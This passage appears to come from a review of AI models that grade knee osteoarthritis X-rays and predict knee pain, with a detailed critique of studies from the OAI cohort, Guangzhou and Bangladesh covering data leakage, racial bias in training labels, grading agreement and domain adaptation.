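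In *An Algorithmic Approach to Understanding Osteoarthritic Knee Pain*, Hill, Byrum and colleagues (2023) partly replicated Pierson and colleagues' work. They trained a similar network to predict KOOS pain from OAI X-rays, but cropped each image to a 14-centimetre square around one knee, partly to remove marks that identify the clinic. On 10,699 test images from 959 people, the network explained 14% of the variance in pain. Pierson and colleagues' network had explained 16% from uncropped images of both knees, so marks at the edge of the film can't have contributed much.

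Hill and colleagues used the same cohort and did not break their results down by race. Their study supports the claim that X-rays contain some information about pain, but it doesn't test the finding about Black and White patients.

They also report that the network flagged 57% (404 of 710) of the painful knees that readers had graded 0, but they don't report how many painless grade 0 knees it flagged by mistake. When they set a similar pain threshold for knees of all grades, the network wrongly flagged 39% of those with less pain. If the error rate was about as high among grade 0 knees, the 57% is only modestly better than chance.

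Later work has also tried to forecast pain, often with the same data. *Machine learning models for clinical and structural knee osteoarthritis prediction*, a review, describes a model by Guan and colleagues (2022) that used OAI data to predict whose pain would worsen over 48 months. Testing the racial finding requires a different cohort that includes Black and White patients and has separate pain scores for each knee.

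### What the network might be detecting

Neither team knows which features its network used. In Pierson and colleagues' study, the KL grade and the 18 other features that readers had scored accounted for 73% of the variation in the network's output. The rest might come from something that radiologists don't look for.

It might also come from familiar features that nobody recorded. OAI readers scored most of the 18 features only in people who developed osteoarthritis on X-ray in at least one knee, and Pierson and colleagues entered zero for everyone else. A faint osteophyte in one of them would have counted as absent, even if any radiologist could have seen it. The 27% therefore overstates how much new information the network found.

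The Science Writer's *A.I. Tool Narrows Pain Disparity for Black Patients with Knee Osteoarthritis* reports that Amanda Nelson, an arthritis researcher in North Carolina who was not involved in the study, suspects the network detects bone starting to harden just under the cartilage. In the same article, the radiology professor Elizabeth Krupinski says that human readers have trouble telling fine textures apart. Both ideas are guesses that could be tested.

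MRI scans were available for 22% of the observations. In this subset, readers' MRI scores for cartilage, meniscus and bone marrow damage explained only 2% of the racial gap, compared with 52% for the network's predictions from X-rays. The MRI scores left out fluid in the joint. *A deep learning method for predicting knee osteoarthritis radiographic progression from MRI* reports a network that identified painful knees with an AUC of 0.72, probably because fluid stands out on MRI. Fluid is therefore a possible cause of pain that the comparison missed, although a front-view X-ray shows soft tissue poorly.

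Ziad Obermeyer, one of Pierson's co-authors, suggests in Science Friday's *Can An Algorithm Explain Your Knee Pain?* (2021) that researchers could find pairs of X-rays that radiologists grade alike but for which the network predicts different levels of pain. They could then compare the patients' MRI scans and ask radiologists what differs between the two knees.

### Causes outside the knee

Some public claims about the study went further than its data. Jure Leskovec, another co-author, told Stanford HAI that "the pain is in the knee", not somewhere else. Even if the full 43% reflects damage in the joint, 6.1 of the 10.6 points remain unexplained.

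Stress and discrimination could plausibly cause part of the remainder. Terry, Fullwood and colleagues (2020) note in *Everyday Discrimination in Adults with Knee Pain* that people who experience discrimination tend to have worse osteoarthritis pain, more disability and poorer physical function. These associations don't prove that discrimination causes the pain, but the link between X-ray features and pain is also an association.

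An X-ray can also reflect causes of pain outside the knee. Hill and colleagues treat the variance in pain that a network explains as a minimum for how much of the pain comes from the knee's structure, but this would be true only if nothing in the image reflected the rest of the patient's life. Body weight shows in the soft tissue around the joint and is correlated with income and with pain elsewhere in the body. Years of heavy work may leave marks on the bone and also wear people down in other ways. Pierson and colleagues adjusted for body mass index but list no adjustment for stress, depression or discrimination.

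A stronger test would compare each person's two knees, as Wang and colleagues did with KL grades. If the knee predicted to be more painful usually is the more painful one, the network must be responding to something in the joint, or at least on that side of the body.

Some of the remaining 6.1 points may also come from inside the knee. A front-view X-ray shows the joint incompletely, and MRI or additional views might explain more of the gap. KOOS scores are also imprecise. According to Hill and colleagues, the score of one person of this age must change by at least 20 points to clearly exceed measurement error. Averages over hundreds of people are much more precise, so a gap of 10.6 points between groups can still be real.

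The network explained only 16% of the variance in pain, against 10% for the KL grade. Pain scores had a standard deviation of 16.2 points, so the typical error was about 14.8 points for the network and 15.4 for the KL grade. A doctor judging how much one patient's knee should hurt would do hardly better with the network than with the KL grade. The network's predictions can still explain part of a difference between group averages, because errors unrelated to race cancel out over many people.

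### A simulated rule for surgery

Patients with higher KL grades are more likely to get a knee replacement, although the guidelines require only some damage on the X-ray. If the KL grade misses damage in Black patients' knees, those patients may not get surgery. Pierson and colleagues simulated this with a rule from earlier research, under which a knee qualifies if it has severe pain and a KL grade of 3 or 4.

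They then replaced the KL grade with the network's predicted pain, sorted into five levels, each with as many knees as the corresponding KL grade. This changed which knees counted as severely damaged while keeping their total number the same. The share of Black participants' knees that counted as severely damaged rose from 11% (95% confidence interval 7–15%) to 22% (17–27%). It rose from 10% to 13% for people with lower incomes and from 9% to 14% for people without a degree.

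Pierson and colleagues call this analysis speculative, and there are two further reasons for caution. The first is that their threshold for severe pain, a KOOS score of 86.1 or below, is lenient and covers 38% of the knees in their test data. Hill and colleagues use "severe" for scores below 50, which only 4% of their test knees had. Many knees that qualify under the simulated rule may hurt too little for anyone to consider replacing them.

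The new rule also counts pain twice. The original rule requires pain and, separately, visible damage. A network trained to predict pain will tend to give its highest scores to painful knees, so more of them will meet both conditions, and the increase will be larger in a group that reports more pain. Only data on patients' outcomes could show whether these extra knees would improve after surgery.

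### Knee replacement as a training label

Obermeyer describes the choice of label as one between training an algorithm to listen to the doctor and training it to listen to the patient. Developers can also use knee replacement as the label. *The KNee OsteoArthritis Prediction (KNOAP2020) challenge* cites networks trained on X-rays to predict which patients will have a knee replaced. This label is convenient because an operation has a date and a billing code, and nobody needs to grade an image or fill in a questionnaire.

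Whether a patient has knee surgery depends on reaching a surgeon, being able to pay and agreeing to the procedure, as well as on the condition of the knee. Health inequality researcher Said Ibrahim, who wrote a commentary on Pierson and colleagues' study, says African American patients are about 40% less likely than others to receive a knee replacement (Health Policy Institute of Ohio's *Using patient feedback in healthcare artificial intelligence could reduce health disparities* (2021)). In the OAI data, Black participants had 0.78 times the odds of knee surgery and more than twice the odds of opioid treatment.

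*Racial disparities in pain and total knee arthroplasty across knee osteoarthritis phenotypes* (Alkhatatbeh, Alkhatatbeh and colleagues, 2026) is by the Guangzhou team that double-graded its own hospital's X-rays. The team used the Emory dataset, which links X-rays to medical records from a hospital system in Atlanta. An algorithm sorted 20,030 people with knee osteoarthritis and a recent pain score into three groups by age, KL grade, pain and other illnesses.

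| Group | People | Mean KL grade | Typical pain (0–10) | Black | White | Knee replaced within 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced damage, older patients | 6,658 | 2.9 | 4.0 | 29% | 59% | 27.8% |
| Mild damage, younger, often injured | 6,134 | 1.7 | 3.9 | 31% | 50% | 6.9% |
| Severe pain, moderate damage | 7,238 | 2.5 | 8.1 | 54% | 30% | 18.3% |

The last column leaves out people who had already had a knee replaced. The group in the most pain was mostly Black, and its members had surgery less often than the older patients with advanced damage, who reported half as much pain.

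The gap persisted after adjustment for KL grade, pain, group, age and sex, with White patients receiving knee replacements at 1.50 times the rate of Black patients (95% confidence interval 1.39–1.62). The figure for Asian patients was 1.48.

The study can't explain the difference, because Alkhatatbeh and colleagues had no data on insurance, income, patients' preferences or individual surgeons. An AI model produced the Emory grades, so any errors in its grading also affect the adjustment for severity. If the KL grade misses damage in Black patients, as Pierson and colleagues suspect, the true difference between equally damaged knees would be larger than 1.50.

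For a developer, the cause of a difference in surgery rates matters less than its effect on the training labels. If 1,000 White and 1,000 Black patients have equally damaged and painful knees, but surgeons replace 150 knees in the first group and 100 in the second, a network that can recognise race from the X-ray minimises its training error by predicting a 15% chance of surgery for the White patients and 10% for the Black patients. If a clinic used these predictions to decide who should see a surgeon first, every Black patient would rank below a White patient with an equally damaged and painful knee.

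A test on new patients from the same hospitals wouldn't expose the problem, because the predictions match the recorded operations in both groups and there would be no performance gap. A network that ignored race would predict 12.5% for everyone and score worse on the same test for overestimating the risk of Black patients. *Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning* describes a similar problem in software that allocated health care, where using costs as the measure could put Black patients at a disadvantage because people who struggle to get care cost less to treat, however ill they are.

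## An American-trained grading model in a Chinese hospital

A joint surgery team in Guangzhou trained KL-FuseNet, a grading network, on OAI X-rays and then tested it on patients from the team's own hospital. In the abstract of their March 2026 paper, Alkhatatbeh and colleagues report that accuracy fell from 70.3% on American knees to 66.1% on Chinese ones, then rose to 80.0% after further training on local X-rays. The full results show a much smaller failure than the abstract suggests, and it is unclear what the extra training corrected.

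### How KL-FuseNet grades a knee

A large convolutional network, ConvNeXt-Base, processes the whole X-ray, and a smaller one, ResNet-50, processes the inner and outer halves of the joint separately. Both halves pass through the same filters, so training on narrowing on one side may help the model recognise it on the other. This could improve its grading of outer-side disease, which Lin and colleagues found to be more common in northern China than in Massachusetts.

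The network uses the combined features to calculate the probability that the knee is above grade 0, above grade 1, above grade 2 and above grade 3. The software then compares each probability with a cutpoint to assign a grade. If the probability of being above grade 1 is 0.6, for example, the knee counts as at least grade 2 with a cutpoint of 0.5 but stays at grade 1 with a cutpoint of 0.65. The four cutpoints control how strictly the model grades, and a developer can move them without changing what the filters have learned. Alkhatatbeh and colleagues chose the cutpoints that gave the highest QWK on a tuning set.

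Two further outputs estimate the probability of each grade and of osteoarthritis (grade 2 or above). These extra components add little accuracy, since a plain ConvNeXt-Base network with a single output reached 67.9% on the same OAI test knees.

### Keeping both knees of a patient together

Alkhatatbeh and colleagues used the same 8,260 OAI images as Alam and colleagues and also aimed to split them by patient. A person's two knees usually resemble each other in bone shape, soft tissue and often disease, so training a network on the right knee makes the left easier to grade. *ShapeMed-Knee*, another study of OAI data, split its data by person for this reason.

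Eye research offers a close parallel. Ullah, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Eye-Specific Supervision and Fellow-Eye Leakage Audit for Multi-Disease Binocular Fundus Recognition*, compared two networks on the same 362 photographs of the retina. Only one of the networks had trained on photographs of the same patients' other eyes. Its AUC was 0.012 higher on average over three repetitions, but this advantage disappeared on patients who were new to both networks.

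Leakage can be far worse when the images are near-copies. *Inflation of test accuracy due to data leakage in deep learning-based classification* (2022) examined cross-sectional scans of tissue, many of which come from the same volume. Splitting them by image instead of by patient or volume raised the Matthews correlation (0 is guessing, 1 is perfect) by 0.07 to 0.43.

Alkhatatbeh and colleagues suggest that grading studies that don't split their data by patient overestimate accuracy by 10 to 20 percentage points. That seems high if the only leak comes from patients with one knee in the training set and the other in the test set. They cite a group of networks by Pi and colleagues that reached 76.9% accuracy on the same 8,260 images, split by image. That is 6.6 points higher than KL-FuseNet, but some of the difference may come from the networks rather than the split.

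The paper's own split may also have been made by image rather than by patient. The paper describes assigning 2,891 patients to training, 620 to tuning and 619 to testing. With two images per patient, the tuning group should have 1,240 images and the testing group 1,238, but the paper gives 1,239 for both. Both groups also contain almost exactly 15% of the images of every grade, which is typical of a split by image and very unlikely for a split by patient.

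The table of counts may be wrong. But if some patients' knees did end up on both sides of the split, the 70.3% for American knees is too high and the true drop in Guangzhou is smaller than it looks. The Guangzhou data can't have this problem, because each patient contributed only one image. The team plans to release its code once a patent application is complete.

### The headline and the full results

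The Guangzhou X-rays were taken in 2020 and 2021 on a single Philips system. The patients were adults with a clinical diagnosis of knee osteoarthritis and no earlier knee surgery. The paper doesn't give their age, sex or weight. The patients stood with bent knees, as in the OAI, so the test didn't include the straight-leg X-rays that could make a model grade too low elsewhere.

Alkhatatbeh and colleagues first applied the trained model to the new population without further training, which is called direct transfer or zero-shot transfer. They then set aside 345 of the images as a test set and used the rest for fine-tuning, which means training the model further on labelled images from the new setting.

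| Test | Knees | Accuracy | Mean absolute error | QWK | AUC for grade 2 or above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OAI test set | 1,239 | 70.3% | 0.313 | 0.881 | 0.981 |
| Guangzhou, whole cohort, direct transfer | 2,295 | 69.7% | 0.313 | 0.916 | 0.982 |
| Guangzhou, test set only, direct transfer | 345 | 66.1% | 0.348 | 0.907 | 0.981 |
| Guangzhou, test set only, after fine-tuning | 345 | 80.0% | 0.206 | 0.950 | 0.984 |

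The 66.1% accuracy in the abstract comes from the 345-image test set. It is the right baseline for judging fine-tuning, because only those images give a fair test of the fine-tuned model. But the whole Guangzhou cohort gives a better estimate of how well the American model transferred. On that cohort, its accuracy was within one percentage point of the OAI result, and its mean absolute error was the same. Its accuracy on the 1,950 images outside the test set works out to 70.3%, the same as the OAI result. Chance alone could explain the lower accuracy on the test set, since about one in nine random samples of 345 images would be at least as far from the cohort's average.

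KL-FuseNet did modestly worse in Guangzhou than its nearly equal accuracy suggests, because the knees there should have been easier to grade. Grade 4 knees made up 17% of the Guangzhou images but only 3% of the OAI images, and the model correctly graded 89% of grade 4 knees in its OAI test set, against 62% of grade 1 and 59% of grade 2. If it had kept its OAI success rate for every grade, the different mix of grades would have raised its overall accuracy in Guangzhou by about 2.6 points. Instead, accuracy fell by 0.6 points, which suggests a loss of about three points. The loss could be as large as five points, because the published success rates imply an OAI accuracy of 72.5%, not 70.3%.

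The model showed no sign of being worse at detecting osteoarthritis (grade 2 or above) in Guangzhou, where its AUC was 0.982, compared with 0.981 in the OAI.

### Why QWK rose

The model appeared to grade Chinese knees better than the American ones it had trained on, with QWK rising from 0.881 to 0.916. Alkhatatbeh and colleagues mention that Guangzhou's more balanced grades favour measures like QWK. They don't calculate by how much, but their published grade counts are enough to work it out.

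| | Grade 0 | Grade 1 | Grade 2 | Grade 3 | Grade 4 | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OAI | 39% | 18% | 26% | 13% | 3% | 1.41 |
| Guangzhou | 28% | 23% | 17% | 15% | 17% | 2.10 |

The QWK approximation needs the mean squared error as well as the variance. The paper doesn't state that error, but accuracy and mean absolute error together imply about 0.35 for the OAI and 0.33 for Guangzhou, if every error larger than one grade was an error of two. This gives

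OAI: 1 − 0.35 / (2 × 1.41) = 0.88

Guangzhou: 1 − 0.33 / (2 × 2.10) = 0.92

Both are very close to the published values. If the Guangzhou grades had been no more spread out than those in the OAI, the same errors would have given a QWK of about 0.88. So almost all of the increase comes from the mix of patients.

Unlike the earlier rise, the further rise from 0.907 to 0.950 after fine-tuning must come from smaller or fewer errors, because both values were measured on the same 345 knees, with the same spread of grades.

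### Testing only on undisputed knees

The Guangzhou cohort contains only knees on which two readers agreed. The team discarded the other 867, or 27% of the 3,162 it had graded. The OAI's readers settled their disagreements, so disputed knees could stay in the data. KL-FuseNet was therefore tested on easier knees in China than in America.

Studies that kept the disputed images show how much this matters. In *The Illusion of Human AI Parity Under Uncertainty*, Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2026) analysed 500 chest X-rays that five radiologists had each read, and took the majority opinion as the correct answer. The table shows how accurately Google's general-purpose model Gemini 3 and three other radiologists detected lung opacity, a hazy or white area in the lung.

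| Agreement among the five radiologists | X-rays | Gemini 3 | Other radiologists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three of five | 106 | 59% | 62% |
| Four of five | 125 | 82% | 83% |
| All five | 269 | 89% | 96% |
| All X-rays | 500 | 81% | 86% |

Keeping only the unanimous X-rays would have raised Gemini 3's score by eight points and the radiologists' by ten, with no change in anyone's ability. The effect varies by finding. For tubes, pacemakers and other devices, Gemini 3 was right on 72% of the unanimous X-rays but 77% of those on which four radiologists agreed.

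A network built for a single task can show the same pattern. *Difficulty Translation in Histopathology Images* (2020) reports an AUC of 0.92 on polyp images with high agreement between experts, 0.67 on images with low agreement, and 0.84 on all images.

KL-FuseNet's accuracy on the 867 discarded knees is unknown because they have no agreed grade to test it against. If a third reader had decided their grades and the model had matched half of them, its accuracy on all 3,162 knees would have been about 64% instead of 69.7%. Under the same assumption, the fine-tuned model's accuracy would have fallen from 80% to 72%.

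The filter may also have raised QWK by spreading out the grades. Readers disagree most about mild disease, so discarding disputed knees tends to leave a larger share of clearly normal and clearly severe ones.

The Guangzhou readers agreed on 73% of the original X-rays, and the fine-tuned model was right on 80% of its test set. These figures don't show that the model is more reliable than the readers, because the test set kept only the knees on which the two readers agreed.

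### What fine-tuning could have taught the model

Alkhatatbeh and colleagues fine-tuned the model using 1,606 Guangzhou images for training and 344 for tuning. They call the procedure "selective", but it updated every weight in the network. They also reset the four cutpoints using the local grades. Correct grades in the test set rose from 228 to 276 out of 345.

After the model trained on local images, its F1 score for grade 1, the most ambiguous grade, rose from 0.582 to 0.723. F1 combines the share of the model's grade 1 calls that are right with the share of true grade 1 knees that it finds. Even before local training, the score was higher in Guangzhou than in the OAI, where it was 0.472. That would be expected if the team had removed many borderline knees, but grade 1 was also more common in Guangzhou, which tends to raise F1.

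The overall gain seems too large for fine-tuning to have only reversed the loss from moving the model to China. Direct transfer lowered performance by perhaps three to five points, and fine-tuning raised it by 14. The fine-tuned model also scored ten points higher than the original had on OAI knees, even though the original was trained on more than three times as many images from that cohort. Much of the gain must have another source. The use of undisputed grades is a likely one, since they are easier to learn from and match. Alkhatatbeh and colleagues list the stricter selection of grades, the more balanced mix and differences in X-ray and grading methods among the possible reasons.

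The model could have learned at least three things from the extra training in Guangzhou. It could have learned local anatomy, such as a different leg shape or more disease on the outer side of the knee. It could have adjusted to the contrast and noise of the Philips system. Or it could have learned how the eight local readers separate neighbouring grades.

A model can become more accurate just by learning the readers' grading habits. For example, a model fine-tuned on the Korean survey that Hong and colleagues analysed would learn to give borderline knees the higher grade, as the survey's rule required.

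Fine-tuning seems to have helped mostly with telling neighbouring grades apart. It raised the average AUC for picking out each individual grade from 0.895 to 0.946, but the AUC for grade 2 or above rose only from 0.981 to 0.984. AUC measures only ranking, so the American model was already about as good as the fine-tuned one at ranking the Guangzhou knees by how likely they were to have osteoarthritis.

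That is consistent with a change in reading habits, but also with other explanations. If the Philips images made every joint space look slightly wider, the model would grade many knees too low while still ranking them correctly. A model trained on the OAI, where grade 4 is rare, might also assign that grade too rarely in a hospital where one knee in six has it.

The team could narrow this down with a simple experiment that keeps the American-trained weights and resets only the four cutpoints on local grades. If that recovered most of the 14 points, the model wouldn't have needed to learn any new anatomy or image features. Adaptation with unlabelled images, which Alam and colleagues tried in Bangladesh, offers another check because it exposes a model to local images without local grades.

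A direct test for reading habits would require the Guangzhou readers to grade American films. A study near Beijing, *Incidence and related risk factors of radiographic knee osteoarthritis* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2021), made this part of routine grading. It used two readers trained at Boston University and added ten OAI films to every batch of 100 local ones. The weighted kappa between the readers was 0.82. In Guangzhou, the same scheme would have added about 320 films. If the local readers had consistently graded the American films higher or lower than the OAI's readers did, the team could have estimated how much of the model's error came from that difference.

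Even then, the effects of the patient population and the equipment could not be separated, because every Guangzhou patient was X-rayed on the same Philips system and no American patient was. Separating them would require X-rays of similar patients on different machines, or of different populations on the same machine.

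## An American-trained grading model in Bangladesh

A test in Bangladesh comes closer than the Guangzhou study to separating the effects of patients and equipment. Alam and colleagues tested KneeFS-Net, their small OAI-trained model, on two groups of Bangladeshi patients, one from a university hospital and one from clinics across the country. The same three radiologists graded the X-rays from both groups. The model's errors were no larger on the hospital X-rays than on the American data, but much larger on the clinic X-rays.

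### Two cohorts and three radiologists

The two cohorts form a dataset called BUET-KOA, after the Bangladesh University of Engineering and Technology. The hospital cohort comes from Bangladesh Medical University, whose archive held 479 knee X-rays from the first half of 2025. The team removed unsuitable views, poor-quality images and knees that had already had surgery, which left 271 knees.

The larger cohort comes from Telerad Bangladesh, a company whose radiologists report on X-rays for clinics elsewhere. Its archive held 14,029 knee X-rays taken at 219 centres between January and August 2026. After similar exclusions, 7,092 knees remained. The three radiologists graded 1,000 of them, each from a different patient. The team later used the other 6,092, which were left ungraded, to adapt the model.

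The radiologists graded the knees without seeing each other's grades or the original reports. The reference grade was the majority grade, or the senior radiologist's grade when all three differed. Disputed knees therefore stayed in the data, unlike in Guangzhou.

| | OAI | Hospital | Teleradiology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graded knees | 8,260 | 271 | 1,000 |
| Mean age | 64 | 53 | 43 |
| Grade 0 | 39% | 26% | 17% |
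| Grade 1 | 18% | 36% | 42% |
| Grade 2 | 26% | 27% | 31% |
| Grade 3 | 13% | 9% | 8% |
| Grade 4 | 3% | 2% | 2% |
| Variance of grades | 1.41 | 0.99 | 0.86 |

The mean age in the last column covers all 7,092 teleradiology knees, including the ungraded ones.

### How much worse the model became

Alam and colleagues first tried direct transfer, using the cutpoints they had chosen on OAI knees. They don't publish the mean squared error, but it can be calculated from their counts of small and large errors. The last row of the table uses the QWK approximation to estimate the QWK that the same errors would have given if each cohort's grades had been as spread out as the OAI's.

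| | OAI test set | Hospital | Teleradiology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 70.3% | 67.9% | 53.6% |
| Mean absolute error | 0.325 | 0.339 | 0.522 |
| Wrong by more than one grade | 2.8% | 1.8% | 5.1% |
| Mean squared error | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.65 |
| QWK | 0.863 | 0.803 | 0.656 |
| QWK at the OAI's spread of grades | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.77 |

At the hospital, QWK fell by 0.06 while the squared error stayed the same. The narrower spread of grades explains nearly all of that drop.

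The teleradiology result is different because the squared error rose by about 70%. Even with the OAI's spread of grades, those errors would give a QWK of only about 0.77. Roughly half of the fall in QWK from 0.863 to 0.656 comes from larger errors and half from the narrower spread of grades.

Some extra error was to be expected, because grade 1 is the hardest grade and both Bangladeshi cohorts have far more of it than the OAI. Based on the published OAI results, if the model had kept its OAI success rate for every grade, its accuracy would have been between about 64% and 68% at the hospital and between about 61% and 68% on the teleradiology X-rays. Its actual accuracy was 67.9% at the hospital, which is within the range, and 53.6% on the teleradiology X-rays, which is well below it.

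The hospital cohort has only 271 knees, however, so the true squared error could plausibly be anywhere from 0.30 to 0.46, and a modest loss of accuracy is still possible. Only five knees were grade 4, and the model recognised two of them. The cohort provides good evidence that the model handled mild disease adequately in these patients, but almost no evidence about severe disease.

### Why image quality is the main suspect

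The contrast between the two cohorts rules out some explanations. If the three radiologists had set the thresholds between grades differently from the OAI's readers, the model should have done badly on both cohorts. Any feature of knee anatomy that is common in Bangladesh and rare in the United States should also have affected both. The team used the same software to crop the knees in both cohorts.

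Alam and colleagues calculated several measures of noise for each X-ray and found that the hospital images resembled those of the OAI, while the teleradiology images varied far more. Most of the teleradiology X-rays also looked grainier, their scale varied, and many had artefacts.

Noise alone can lower accuracy in this way. Prezja, Annala and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the Efficacy of Base Data Augmentation Methods*, added random noise to the same 8,260 OAI images, keeping the patients and grades fixed. Accuracy fell from 64.4% on the original images to 61.9% with 5% noise, 59.1% with 10%, 47.8% with 20% and 18.6% with 50%. Because they also added the noise to the training images, each network could adapt to it. A network trained on clean images, as KneeFS-Net was, would probably lose more accuracy. *AGE-Net* (2026) reports that the errors of its own grading network, and of the networks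 it was compared with, grew as noise, brightness changes and covered patches increased.

The noise doesn't seem to have made the radiologists agree less. Their average pairwise QWK was 0.869 on the teleradiology X-rays and 0.849 at the hospital, even though the narrower spread of grades should have lowered the teleradiology figure. So the signs of disease were still visible in the grainy images, but the model failed to use them.

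None of this proves that image quality was the cause, and Alam and colleagues say they did not test that explanation directly. Differences in patients' ages could produce the same contrast between the cohorts as noise. The OAI recruited nobody under 45, whereas the average teleradiology patient was 43, so many of these patients were younger than anyone in the training data. Patients of that age are more likely to have an X-ray because of an injury, and their bones may look different from those of the older people the model was trained on. The hospital patients were 53 on average and nearly all middle-aged, so they fit the OAI's age range much better.

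The cropping software may also contribute. The team had trained it on OAI images, and its crops determine where the model checks for changes at the edges of the joint. An expert checked the crops in both cohorts, and the team excluded failures, but slightly misplaced crops may still be more common in poor-quality images.

The team could separate these explanations with the data it already has. It could sort the 1,000 knees by noise and by age and see which predicts the model's errors. It could also degrade the hospital X-rays until they match the teleradiology ones. If accuracy fell to about 54% with the same patients and grades, the team could rule out age as the main cause.

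Routine use would probably be harder than this test, which excluded unreadable images and every view except the one taken from back to front. Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, point out that filtering by image quality has much the same effect as changing the scanner, because the model is then used on images that differ from those in the study. *Development of a convolutional neural network for diagnosing osteoarthritis*, the paper on the Brazilian network, similarly warns against extrapolating its results from standardised research X-rays to ordinary clinics, where a front-to-back view with a straight leg is more common.

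### Six ways to train the model

Alam and colleagues then compared six training strategies on the teleradiology cohort. They divided the 1,000 graded knees into five groups of 200. For strategies that needed local grades, they trained on 600 knees, tuned on 200 and tested on the other 200, rotating the groups so that each knee was in the test set once.

Direct transfer was the baseline. The simplest alternative was to ignore the OAI and train only on the local grades.

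The next strategy was unsupervised domain adaptation, which uses graded images from the old setting and ungraded images from the new one. Before a network assigns a grade, it converts the image into a list of numbers called features. The team used CORAL, which compares how these features vary, alone and together, in the two cohorts. They trained the network both to reproduce the OAI grades and to make the patterns of variation match across the cohorts. This discourages the network from using features that noise distorts, because their patterns would differ between the cohorts.

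Self-supervised pretraining also uses ungraded images, but it comes before any grading. The method, DINO, uses two copies of the network, a student and a teacher. Software cuts two large and four small views from one X-ray. The teacher processes the large views and the student processes all six. Training adjusts the student until its output for one view matches the teacher's output for another view of the same knee, and the teacher's weights slowly follow the student's. The student can match the teacher only by encoding something the views share, such as the shape of the bones.

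The network could also succeed by encoding which cohort the image came from. To prevent this, the team swapped some of the coarse brightness patterns between OAI and teleradiology images, randomly varied the sharpness, noise and compression, and added a CORAL penalty. A simple classifier using the pretrained network's frozen features reached a QWK of 0.573 on OAI knees, compared with 0.148 for an untrained network, showing that pretraining had taught the network something about the disease. The team then trained the pretrained network on OAI grades alone.

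The last two strategies used joint training, with half of each batch of images from the OAI and half from the graded teleradiology knees. One started from random weights and the other from the pretrained network.

| Strategy | Local grades | QWK | Accuracy | Mean squared error | Average success rate per grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct transfer | No | 0.656 | 53.6% | 0.65 | 53% |
| Local grades only | Yes | 0.707 | 58.5% | 0.50 | 47% |
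| Unsupervised domain adaptation | No | 0.703 | 66.3% | 0.45 | 52% |
| Pretraining, then OAI grades | No | 0.738 | 61.3% | 0.54 | 60% |
| Joint training | Yes | 0.783 | 61.9% | 0.40 | 54% |
| Pretraining, then joint training | Yes | 0.823 | 67.4% | 0.34 | 77% |

The last column averages the success rates for the five grades, so the 23 grade 4 knees count as much as the 422 grade 1 knees.

Pretraining followed by joint training gave the best result on every measure. The model misgraded only three of the 1,000 knees by more than one grade, down from 51, and identified all 23 grade 4 knees. Its squared error was slightly lower than that of the original model on the OAI. Training on local grades alone did badly on severe disease because 600 knees include only about 45 of grade 3 and 14 of grade 4, and the OAI supplied more examples of these grades.

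### How much of the gain needed local grades

Alam and colleagues conclude that most of the recovery came from local grades. That is true if recovery is measured by QWK. Unsupervised domain adaptation, which used no local grades, raised QWK by 0.047, just over a quarter of the 0.167 that the best strategy gained. But it raised accuracy by 12.7 percentage points, almost all of the best strategy's 13.8, and removed nearly two-thirds of the excess squared error.

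QWK also ranks the two label-free strategies in the opposite order from accuracy and squared error, because its formula includes the spread of the model's grades as well as that of the reference grades. For the same squared error, a wider spread of model grades raises QWK. The published figures imply that domain adaptation bunched the model's grades closer together than the radiologists' grades, while pretraining spread them further apart.

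Bunching is a weakness, though. Domain adaptation left the average success rate per grade at about 52%, so the improvement it produced must have come from the common mild grades. That may be good enough for some uses, but a clinic that wants to find patients who may need surgery would care more about the severe grades.

Domain adaptation greatly improved accuracy without using any information about how the local radiologists grade, so a large part of the model's original error must have come from something other than their grading habits. Image quality could explain it, but so could differences between these patients and those in the training data.

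The strategies that used local grades had another advantage, because the team reset their cutpoints on local knees but kept the OAI's cutpoints for the other strategies. This makes the comparison harder to interpret. *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* (2023) warns that tuned cutpoints may stop working when the mix of diagnoses changes, and grade 1 is more than twice as common here as in the OAI. According to *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (2024), a light adjustment of a model's outputs can often correct for a different mix of diagnoses, but only if nothing else has changed. As in Guangzhou, resetting only the cutpoints of the direct-transfer model would have shown how much this step helps by itself.

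It is also unclear how much the 6,092 local images contributed to joint training. Pretraining raised the QWK of joint training by 0.041 (95% confidence interval 0.016–0.067), but the comparison was with a network that started from random weights, which developers rarely do. In *Self-Supervised Learning for Knee Osteoarthritis*, Rajamohan, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared random weights with pretraining on about 57,000 ungraded knee X-rays and pretraining on ImageNet, which contains 1.2 million everyday photographs. They then trained each network on a tenth of the OAI's grades and repeated this ten times. The average success rate per grade was 61.9% from random weights, 63.6% with the best knee pretraining and 64.6% with ImageNet.

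If the same holds in Bangladesh, photographs would have helped as much as the teleradiology archive did. It may not hold, because Rajamohan and colleagues tested grading only on clean OAI images, which had no unfamiliar noise for a model to adapt to. Testing a version of KneeFS-Net pretrained only on OAI images would show whether the local archive matters.

### What ungraded images cannot teach

Ungraded images can't reveal a difference in grading conventions. If two clinics have identical X-rays but different rules for what counts as an osteophyte, any method that uses only the images will produce the same model for both, and that model must grade some X-rays incorrectly for at least one clinic.

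Castro and colleagues call this annotation shift. They see no clear solution unless the developer knows how the labelling changed, and expect that someone may have to regrade part of the data. *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) uses the term concept shift and ranks it as the most severe kind of difference between datasets.

Matching features can cause grading errors when the two cohorts contain different proportions of each grade. If the features matched perfectly, a model with one set of cutpoints would assign grades in the same proportions in both cohorts. A model that graded every OAI knee correctly would then call 39% of the teleradiology knees grade 0, when only 17% are. Adding up the surplus for each grade shows that it would misgrade at least 29% of the teleradiology knees. CORAL matches only some properties of the features, so this minimum doesn't strictly apply to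 KneeFS-Net, but CORAL still pushes the predicted grade proportions in the two cohorts closer together.

Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019) proved a general version of this trade-off in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*. They also give a simple example of how matching can ruin a rule that worked. Cases from one setting lie between −1 and 0 on a line, and cases from the other lie between 1 and 2. The positive cases are those between −½ and 1½, so one rule is right in both settings. Shifting both groups to lie between 0 and 1 makes them match perfectly. But the positive cases then fill the upper half for the first group and the lower half for the second, so any rule that is right for one group is wrong for the other.

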